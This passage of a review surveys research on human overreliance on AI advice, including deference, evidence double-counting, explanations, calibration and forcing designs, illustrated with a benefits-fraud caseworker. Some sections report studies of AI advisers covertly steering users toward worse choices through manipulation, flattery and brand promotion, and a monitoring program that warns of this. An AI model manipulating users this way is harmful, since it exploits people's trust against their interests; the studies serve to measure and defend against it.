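Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that someone had tested the system, as hospitals normally would. An earlier version of the experiment, with internet volunteers and no mention of AI, gave similar results, so people may be slow to question any official-looking category. The physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability and their feelings about AI in general did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug.

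### Advisers with a hidden aim

Some wrong recommendations are deliberate, as when a company designs an assistant to sell a product. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss everyday choices with an AI adviser. Some chose among products such as fitness trackers, while others decided how to handle problems such as a fight with a friend. Each choice had one good option and three worse ones. A neutral version of the adviser tried to benefit the user, a second secretly promoted a worse option, and a third did the same using a list of established manipulation tactics.

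In the emotional scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative adviser and 13 per cent with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with the manipulative advisers. Giving one of the manipulative advisers a list of tactics made no reliable difference. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the version published in the journal PNAS in September, reports that the prompt offered the adviser 100 points for the hidden option, 50 for another bad one and none for the best.

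Most people still found the manipulative advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 87 per cent of participants found the manipulative adviser without tactics helpful and 79 per cent found the one with tactics helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor way to detect a manipulative adviser. Some participants became suspicious without prompting, including 29 per cent of those who discussed purchases with the adviser that used tactics.

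The choices were hypothetical. The advisers also had participants' personality profiles and at least ten turns of conversation, which gave them more opportunity to persuade than a single score on a screen would have. The fraud program doesn't converse with the caseworker, but she still can't tell from its output whether the supplier tuned it to produce more flags.

### Does the "AI" label change how experts correct a mistake?

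None of this shows whether people would treat the same bad advice differently if it came from a person. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review student work already marked 5 out of 10. Half read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient.

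When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average. Those who thought it came from an algorithm ended up 1.59 points away, so they corrected the same mistake less. Adjusted for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the average distance from the fair grade among teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

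The "AI" label mattered less than the headline figure suggests. A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would be 3 points below the fair grade, and teachers who thought the mark came from a colleague still left nearly half of that error in place. Some of the remaining error may reflect their own grading habits, which can't be separated out because no group graded the work without a suggested mark. But anchoring on any suggested number probably accounts for much of it, and the "AI" label added some further error when the mark was harsh.

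It isn't clear why. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the algorithm's perceived ability, but they asked about this only after the teachers had graded the work, and teachers generally rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's. The difference was larger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, though the comparisons between groups are uncertain. If the result extends to benefits decisions, it is bad for claimants, because a wrong fraud flag is also an unduly harsh judgement from a computer.

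### Mistaking the same evidence for a second opinion

People can also make mistakes by giving sensible advice too much weight. *Human AI Collaboration Can Backfire, MIT Finds* (Nour ITS, November 2026) reported an MIT result that people sometimes mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical paper mostly by MIT researchers, explains how this can make decisions worse.

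Suppose that of 500 claims, 100 are fraudulent and 400 are honest. A payslip is missing from 30 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of the honest ones, so 30 fraudulent and 40 honest claims lack one. If the caseworker sees that a claim has no payslip, the chance that it is fraudulent is 30/70, or 43 per cent.

Now suppose that a simple program flags every claim with a missing payslip and checks nothing else. She has already seen that the payslip is missing, so the flag adds no information and the chance of fraud is still 43 per cent. But if she takes the flag for a second, independent sign of fraud, she will expect to see both signs in 9 fraudulent claims (30 per cent of 30 per cent) and 4 honest ones (10 per cent of 10 per cent). She would then put the chance of fraud at 9/13, or 69 per cent. By counting the missing payslip twice, she would conclude that the claim is probably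 fraudulent when it is probably honest.

If the program had instead found something equally informative in tax records that she can't see, 69 per cent would be correct. To know how much weight to give a flag, she needs to know what it is based on as well as how accurate the program is.

Amin and colleagues call the share of the AI's information that the person already has the overlap. In their model, people who ignore overlap count the shared information twice, but they still benefit from AI when there is little of it. With moderate overlap, AI makes their decisions worse until it is accurate enough to outweigh this double-counting. With a great deal of overlap, having the AI assist the person is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

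The paper derives these results from assumptions and doesn't include an experiment. It assumes that people ignore overlap completely and never learn to allow for it. In earlier experiments, people neglected such correlations when they combined sources, which is some evidence for the assumption. The radiologists who did worse with an uncertain AI also fit the pattern, although they generally gave the AI too little weight, which has the opposite effect.

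If double-counting is common, the most accurate program may not be the most useful one. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Moehring in which a slightly weaker AI could sometimes help people more if its developers trained it on information that the users didn't already have. The benefits office might do better with a program that searches tax records than with one that rereads the file the caseworker already has, even if the second is more accurate on its own.

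## Do explanations and confidence figures help people catch errors?

In most experiments, showing people the reasons for a recommendation hasn't helped them notice when those reasons were bad, though designers often hope it will. Explanations have often made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. They do seem to help when they make the answer itself easier to check.

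### Experiments in which explanations did not help

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI was much more accurate than the people in early studies that credited explanations with better decisions. Anything that made people follow the AI more would therefore have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions (the experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed). Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation.

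On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Accuracy rose to 89 per cent when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, and was 88 per cent when they also saw the words behind the recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explaining its recommended answer lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and law-school questions but raised it by about 5 per cent on book reviews, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were mostly on reviews that people found easy. Explanations written by a human expert did no better overall than the confidence figure alone.

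The AI's own explanations of the reviews came from LIME, which only estimates which words mattered. A defender of Rudin's view could reply that people need to see the real calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. Some saw the whole formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only the price it produced. People who saw a two-feature version became better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow it more closely when that would have helped them.

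The last apartment in the main experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout nearly eliminated the difference, so the formula had probably drawn people's attention away from the apartment. This result comes mostly from one invented apartment. A caseworker adding up 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 might similarly overlook two equal payments four weeks apart.

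Faulty AI can mislead professionals too, even when it explains its output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients could not breathe properly. Without AI, their accuracy was 73 per cent. An ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The researchers also built biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

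The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays, and for the biased model they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. A picture published with the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows highlights on the bones and none on the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The 2.3-point benefit of the heat maps could easily be due to chance. The true benefit could also be as large as 7.2 points, but even that would leave much of the harm caused by the biased model.

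Other experts have gained little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5 per cent, not a significant further gain. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that popular, general-purpose explanation methods did not improve the performance of specialists in e-commerce fraud, whose work is closer to that of the benefits office.

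### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations often fail because most of them describe how the AI reached its answer, while the person deciding needs to know whether the answer is right. In their view, an explanation helps people to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has a way out. If it only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If it also draws a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding one. Many hard problems in computer science have this form. For example, finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no neighbours match can take very long, but anyone can quickly check a proposed colouring. Such an explanation doesn't need to be faithful to how the AI found the answer, because a valid path proves that there is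 a way out. However, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the two together did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three they did, with or without explanations. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known.

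By this standard, "missing payslip, +1.2" is a poor explanation, because it accounts for the score but doesn't help the caseworker find out whether the man committed fraud. A note that reads "payment from a second employer on 9 March, payroll record, page 2" would give her a record to check. She could then establish whether the second job existed, but she still couldn't be sure of fraud, because he might have misunderstood what he had to declare. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree.

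In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong exits.

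The form of the explanation also mattered. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", did not reduce overreliance in medium mazes, presumably because tracing them is tedious. People overrelied less when a right answer earned them more money. These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. But whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who checked carefully could find the mistake. Checking a benefits file carefully may not reveal a wrong accusation, because the accusation can rest on facts that are all true.

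### When is a check worth the time?

The trade-off can be written as a rule. The caseworker should check a recommendation if

cost of checking < chance the tool is wrong × chance the check reveals the error × loss avoided

Suppose the program is wrong about one flag in five, a check reveals half of its errors, and each error she catches saves the office 30 minutes of correcting records and answering complaints. A check then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 minutes, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. A five-minute check would become worthwhile if a link to the right line of the payroll record cut it to two minutes.

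| Situation | Chance wrong | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Worth of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| The explanation makes errors easier to see | 0.2 | 0.9 | 30 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| The program is ten times as reliable | 0.02 | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 18 seconds |
| The loss includes harm to the family | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 hours | 1 hour |

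The rule is simplified, and it assumes that checking never leads the caseworker to reject a correct recommendation. Still, it shows why people might reasonably stop checking a very reliable tool. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends heavily on whose losses are counted. The caseworker spends the two minutes, but the family bears most of the harm from a mistake, so a worthwhile check can seem like a waste of time to the caseworker.

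### Confidence figures and calibration

To apply the rule, she needs to know how likely a particular recommendation is to be wrong. A confidence figure is supposed to provide this information. Such figures are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right, so that 80 per cent of the recommendations it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

Suppose the program makes 50 flags with 90 per cent confidence, of which 40 are correct, and 50 with 70 per cent confidence, of which 35 are correct. The 70 per cent figure is accurate, and the 90 per cent figure is ten points too high. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighting each by its share of the cases. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points.

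Besides being well calibrated, a useful confidence figure has to be higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones. The program is right about 75 of these 100 flags, so it could display "75 per cent" beside every one and have a calibration error of zero, but that wouldn't tell the caseworker which flags to check first.

This may be why overall accuracy figures help so little. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) describe a controlled study in which 272 people received information about an AI system's performance in one of five ways. Stating its overall accuracy, which they say is the most common approach, did not improve decisions. Describing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident but wrong. The participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better.

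The benefits office could do something like this. Suppose the program is right about 80 per cent of all flags but was right about only 12 of the last 40 that involved four-weekly pay. For the warehouse worker, the chance of an error rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and by the rule above a check is worth 10.5 minutes. But somebody has to decide which cases count as similar, and if the office matched cases by changes of address instead, it would miss the problem with paydays. The office would also have to start following up overturned flags.

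Confidence scores may need correcting before people see them. Bansal and colleagues found that their review classifier's raw scores were poorly calibrated, and they corrected them before showing them to participants. An office that buys a program with uncorrected scores can't assume it will get the same benefit.

### Fluent reasoning

Language models produce explanations in sentences, which are easier to read than a list of weights. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI, and the rest had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than doctors without AI and 7.2 points higher than doctors who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

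Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors, but some of their figures weaken this conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the bare format. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases, against 75), so some doctors had better advice. One analysis that adjusted for this still showed a benefit from the reasoning, but another, limited to cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, found no significant effect.

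The third format was a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis was wrong, doctors adopted it between 63 and 80 per cent of the time, at least twice as often as with the other formats, even though the list gave them four alternatives to consider.

People may also prefer formats in which errors are harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. Participants preferred reasoning that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding errors in a plain series of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often, and they had high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to verify it. If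 the benefits office let its caseworkers vote on how a language model should present its reasoning, they might well choose a format that makes errors harder to find.

### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of source links. The study gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half the responses were wrong. The last column below averages people's accuracy over right and wrong responses.

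| What came with Theta's answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers sound more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

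The best format depends on how often the model is right. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had behaved in the same way, they would have scored about 74 per cent with both explanations and sources, 72 per cent with explanations alone and 69 per cent with sources alone. A designer who cares mainly about average accuracy might therefore keep the explanations, while one who worries most about rare, serious errors might prefer sources alone.

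Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Those who did could find real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong. In written responses, 45 participants said they had not followed Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. Others wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. A model that cites irrelevant or invented pages would still gain that credibility without giving anyone a way to catch its mistakes.

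Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own figures, about 213 million people in Brazil and 430 million in South America, make the share roughly half. People followed the self-contradictory explanations 69.7 per cent of the time and the consistent ones 83.3 per cent of the time. So contradictions put some people off, but most still accepted the wrong answer. With only three such cases, the particular questions may also have contributed to the difference.

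### Stated uncertainty

A language model's answer can also include a statement of how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants saw only the text of each answer and estimated the chance that it was right.

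Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, while people's confidence was higher for it only 59 to 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that their explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

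People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. People's estimates of whether the model was right then became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough to replace the answers they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

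Bansal and colleagues found something similar when they showed people arguments for two answers whenever their AI was unsure. People agreed less often with the recommendations it was unsure of, but their accuracy did not clearly rise. The caseworker is better placed than these participants because she can ring the employer, and stated uncertainty should be more useful to someone who can act on it.

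The models that Steyvers and colleagues used (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently. Any model's stated uncertainty is useful only if the model indicates when it can't answer reliably. For example, one model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, decline to answer 18 and get two wrong. Another might get the same 80 right and guess on the other 20, getting four right by luck. A test that counts only right answers would rank the second model higher, but a user who believed every answer would accept 16 false answers from the second model and two from the first.

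A separate program could give warnings when the model doesn't. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them through flattery, brand promotion and similar tactics. Some participants also had a program that watched the conversation for these tactics. Only one of the program's four versions clearly worked. It gave a plain warning at the moment of the steering, and reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. Its users did not report being more aware of the manipulation. Like the people in the study by Gurney and colleagues, they made better choices without feeling they understood the system better. Across the whole experiment, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

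## Which designs get people to think before they accept?

Explanations, sources and confidence figures help only the people who look at them. Some designers have therefore tried to make users think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by hiding it until users record their own answer. This approach has reduced overreliance in some experiments and made no difference in others, including a trial with physicians published in November 2026.

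### Quick and slow thinking

Many of these designs draw on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it sparingly because it takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply the theory to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They think that people form a general impression of how competent the system is and then follow or ignore its advice out of habit, whereas designers tend to assume that people study each explanation and judge whether it makes sense. The mere presence of an explanation can improve people's impression of the system. The caseworker might confirm the 0.82 because the program has usually seemed sensible, and the list of contributions beside the score makes the program seem more sensible.

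A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit as a person makes a decision. Doctors have used checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. The medical evidence is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about biases did. However, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors.

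Quick thinking isn't always careless. An experienced caseworker who recognises four-weekly pay at a glance is using System 1, and Buçinca and colleagues accept that such pattern matching is an important part of expertise. Slow thinking can't supply missing knowledge. Someone who has never heard of four-weekly pay could puzzle over the two payments for ten minutes and still suspect a second job. Psychologists dispute whether the mind has two separate systems, but the designs depend only on the assumption that people miss some errors they could have spotted if they had looked. A forcing step can help with those errors, but probably not with others.

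### Deciding first, waiting, or asking for the advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing something else. An attentive person could notice this by comparing the list with the picture.

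Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others went through one of three forcing steps. They either answered alone first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, or saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The table covers only the meals on which the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
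|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the wrong ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredients | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion for both | – | 30% | 26% |

Wrong advice made people worse at choosing what to remove, and the forcing steps undid a little under half of that damage. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The three steps didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

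Forcing did not improve accuracy over all the meals. People removed the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with a forcing step and 56 per cent without one. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, we can work out roughly how people did when it was right:

- without forcing, (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72 per cent
- with forcing, (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67 per cent

So people caught more of the AI's errors but seem to have used its good advice less. An office might accept that trade-off if wrongly stopping a family's payments is worse than missing a fraud.

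Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The trade-off looks fairly mild in the group averages. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they did not rate them as significantly less likeable or more demanding.

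The benefit also depended on need for cognition, meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who got both ingredients right from 2 to 11 per cent. Among low scorers the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. But on the easier choice of what to remove, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent.

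### Partial explanations

A partial explanation leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to work out the rest. For example, the fraud program could highlight the two payments and their dates without stating what it concludes from them. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment on partial explanations by de Jong, Paananen and others. Participants engaged with the explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions.

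Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that partial solutions in that experiment reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. This fits the view that people check more when checking takes little effort. A user given a full solution only has to verify it, while a user given a partial one must also solve the rest of the problem.

### Questions instead of answers

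A system can also phrase its explanations as questions. Fischer and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Danry and others that changed explanations such as "The patient has the flu because of a headache" to questions such as "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" People who got the questions were better at judging whether the reasoning was logically valid. That skill is useful, but narrower than working out whether the patient has the flu.

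Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, propose a "reflection machine", a second program that monitors a decision tool and questions the person about to accept its advice. They illustrate the need for one with the case of a 40-year-old man with chronic back pain. A decision tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28 per cent, so the surgeon sent him to a pain-management programme, which did not cure the pain. A physiotherapist there thought he might have a narrowed spinal canal, because the pain spread to his legs when he walked and the leg pain eased when he rested. A scan confirmed the diagnosis, and three months after an operation he had no symptoms. A reflection machine would have raised the possibility of a narrowed spinal canal with the surgeon at the start.

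Its questions would draw on the weakest evidence for the decision the person is about to make, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and any missing evidence that could change the result. If the caseworker were about to confirm the warehouse worker's flag, the machine might ask:

- Do three changes of address tell you anything about his earnings?
- Why are the two payments equal and four weeks apart?
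- Have you asked him for another copy of the payslip?

The question about the payments is the one most likely to save his benefit, but the machine could produce it only if somebody had designed it to check pay dates. If it received only the program's three features, the data would show that his income had changed but give no reason to ask about paydays. One of the two orthopaedic specialists who reviewed Fischer and colleagues' work raised a similar concern, saying that it is difficult to ask about information the data don't contain.

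Fischer and colleagues offer a systematic way to write such questions. They combined Socratic questions, which teachers use to make students examine their own thinking, with a bank of questions that people ask about AI systems. This produced ten types of question, which the caseworker's office could adapt as follows.

| What the question is about | A question for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Information in the case | Is the "change in income" a pay rise, a second job or a second payday? |
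| Relevance of the data | How much should his house moves count in this case? |
| The dataset | Did the developers include people on four-weekly pay? |
| Whether the conclusion follows | If he received £1,800 in March, does it follow that he hid a job? |
| Alternatives | What else would produce two equal payments? |
| Her own assumptions | What did you expect to find before you opened the file? |
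| The people affected | What does the claimant say about it? |
| Consequences | What will the family live on if the flag is wrong? |
| What could be changed | Could he send the payslip again before you decide? |
| The model's behaviour | Would the program have flagged him with the payslip on file? |

At forty flags a day, this would come to 400 questions. A sensible office would put one or two on the screen and leave the rest for training or meetings. An education researcher suggested to Fischer and colleagues that a school could hang a poster of the questions in the staff room. Fischer and colleagues warn that questions can push people towards an answer. For example, "Why are you ignoring the payroll record?" pressures the caseworker to confirm. They also advise against letting a language model write the questions, because its questions might be irrelevant or unreliable.

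People may find it hard to answer a question about their own assumptions honestly, and a record of what they did could help. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built a writing tool that shows users how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. The tool seemed to make people more aware of what they had reused, though only four people tried it. The benefits office could similarly show the caseworker how many of her last forty flags she confirmed without opening the payroll record.

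### Evidence for and against

In 2023 Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, an approach that drops the recommendation altogether. As Fischer and colleagues describe it, the system shows evidence for and against a decision, and the user draws a conclusion from it. In the warehouse worker's case, the screen would not show the caseworker the 0.82. It would list the £900 gap in the worker's declared earnings and the missing payslip as signs of fraud, and the equal payments four weeks apart and the lack of a second employer as evidence against it.

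Fischer and colleagues report on only one trial, by Cabitza and others, in which evidence for and against did little to improve physicians' diagnoses, although the physicians valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions. Greater confidence is a doubtful benefit when accuracy barely improves, since it could make someone less willing to reconsider.

The layout can also imply a recommendation even when none is stated. If the caseworker's screen listed seven signs of fraud and two signs of honesty, she could easily infer the program's assessment without a score. The seven signs might also repeat a single fact, as when a missing payslip makes his earnings "unverified" and his file "incomplete".

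### Asking about the assumptions in a plan

Language models often write a plan before they start a task, which gives users a chance to catch mistakes early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

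One group had to pick a step and identify what the model had assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers compared that feedback with the planted errors.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group. The difference was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. It did better than the "what if" question, but the results don't show that it did better than no question.

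An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks contradicts the raw figures. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of accurate feedback were less than half the control group's (an odds ratio of 0.45). The adjusted analysis exactly reverses the raw ranking of all four groups, as well as the finding that people did worse on tasks with errors. One possible explanation is that it counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, the assumptions question did lead to more accurate feedback than no question, but someone would have to check the data to confirm this.

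Ghosh and colleagues also write that users found the "what if" question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the ratings did not differ significantly. People rated the two questions together as most helpful, even though the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the "what if" question.

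Asking about assumptions might work better because it can lead people to the actual problem with a plan. Suppose a language model plans to compare a claimant's declared earnings with the payroll record for March. If the caseworker asks what this step takes for granted, she may realise that it assumes one payday a month, which she can check in the file. If she asks what happens if the step fails, she is more likely to imagine a missing payroll record, which isn't the problem here.

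### Physicians who decided first and still gave way

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether deciding first would help people notice that an AI was breaking down. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, a further clue that something was wrong.

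Half of the physicians saw the advice before they listened. The others gave an answer first and could then revise it. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Deciding first did not help overall, though the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, the physicians who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first, but with 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

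The physicians who decided first gave about equally accurate first answers throughout, so they hadn't become worse at listening but were giving up correct answers. In the last block the AI was always wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so it disagreed with a physician only when the physician was right. Every change of mind in response to its advice replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

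The figure of 96 per cent may explain a lot of this. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If she believes the 96 per cent, then over 100 recordings she should expect

- to be right when the AI is wrong on 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 recordings
- to be wrong when the AI is right on 0.20 × 96 = 19.2 recordings

When they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right six times out of seven, so it is reasonable for her to give way. If she knew that the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time, she should usually keep her own answer, because she would be right in 32 of their disagreements and the AI in 12. Thinking harder about the heart sound would not have told her how accurate the AI was. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar, that the reported accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement rather than the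 AI.

A record of physicians' first answers could still be useful to the hospital. On the same assumptions, the physician's first answer would differ from the AI's on 26 of 100 recordings when the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, and on 80 of 100 when it was always wrong. Someone who counted the disagreements would notice that the AI was failing, even if every physician switched to its answer every time.

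Other forcing steps have failed too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a study with 373 participants in which three such steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. In their own experiment with a chatbot that steered its users, the plain warning worked, but a version that also required a written response did not clearly work. People followed 63.0 per cent of the steered recommendations with that version, compared with 71.7 per cent without any warning.

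### What separates the successes from the failures

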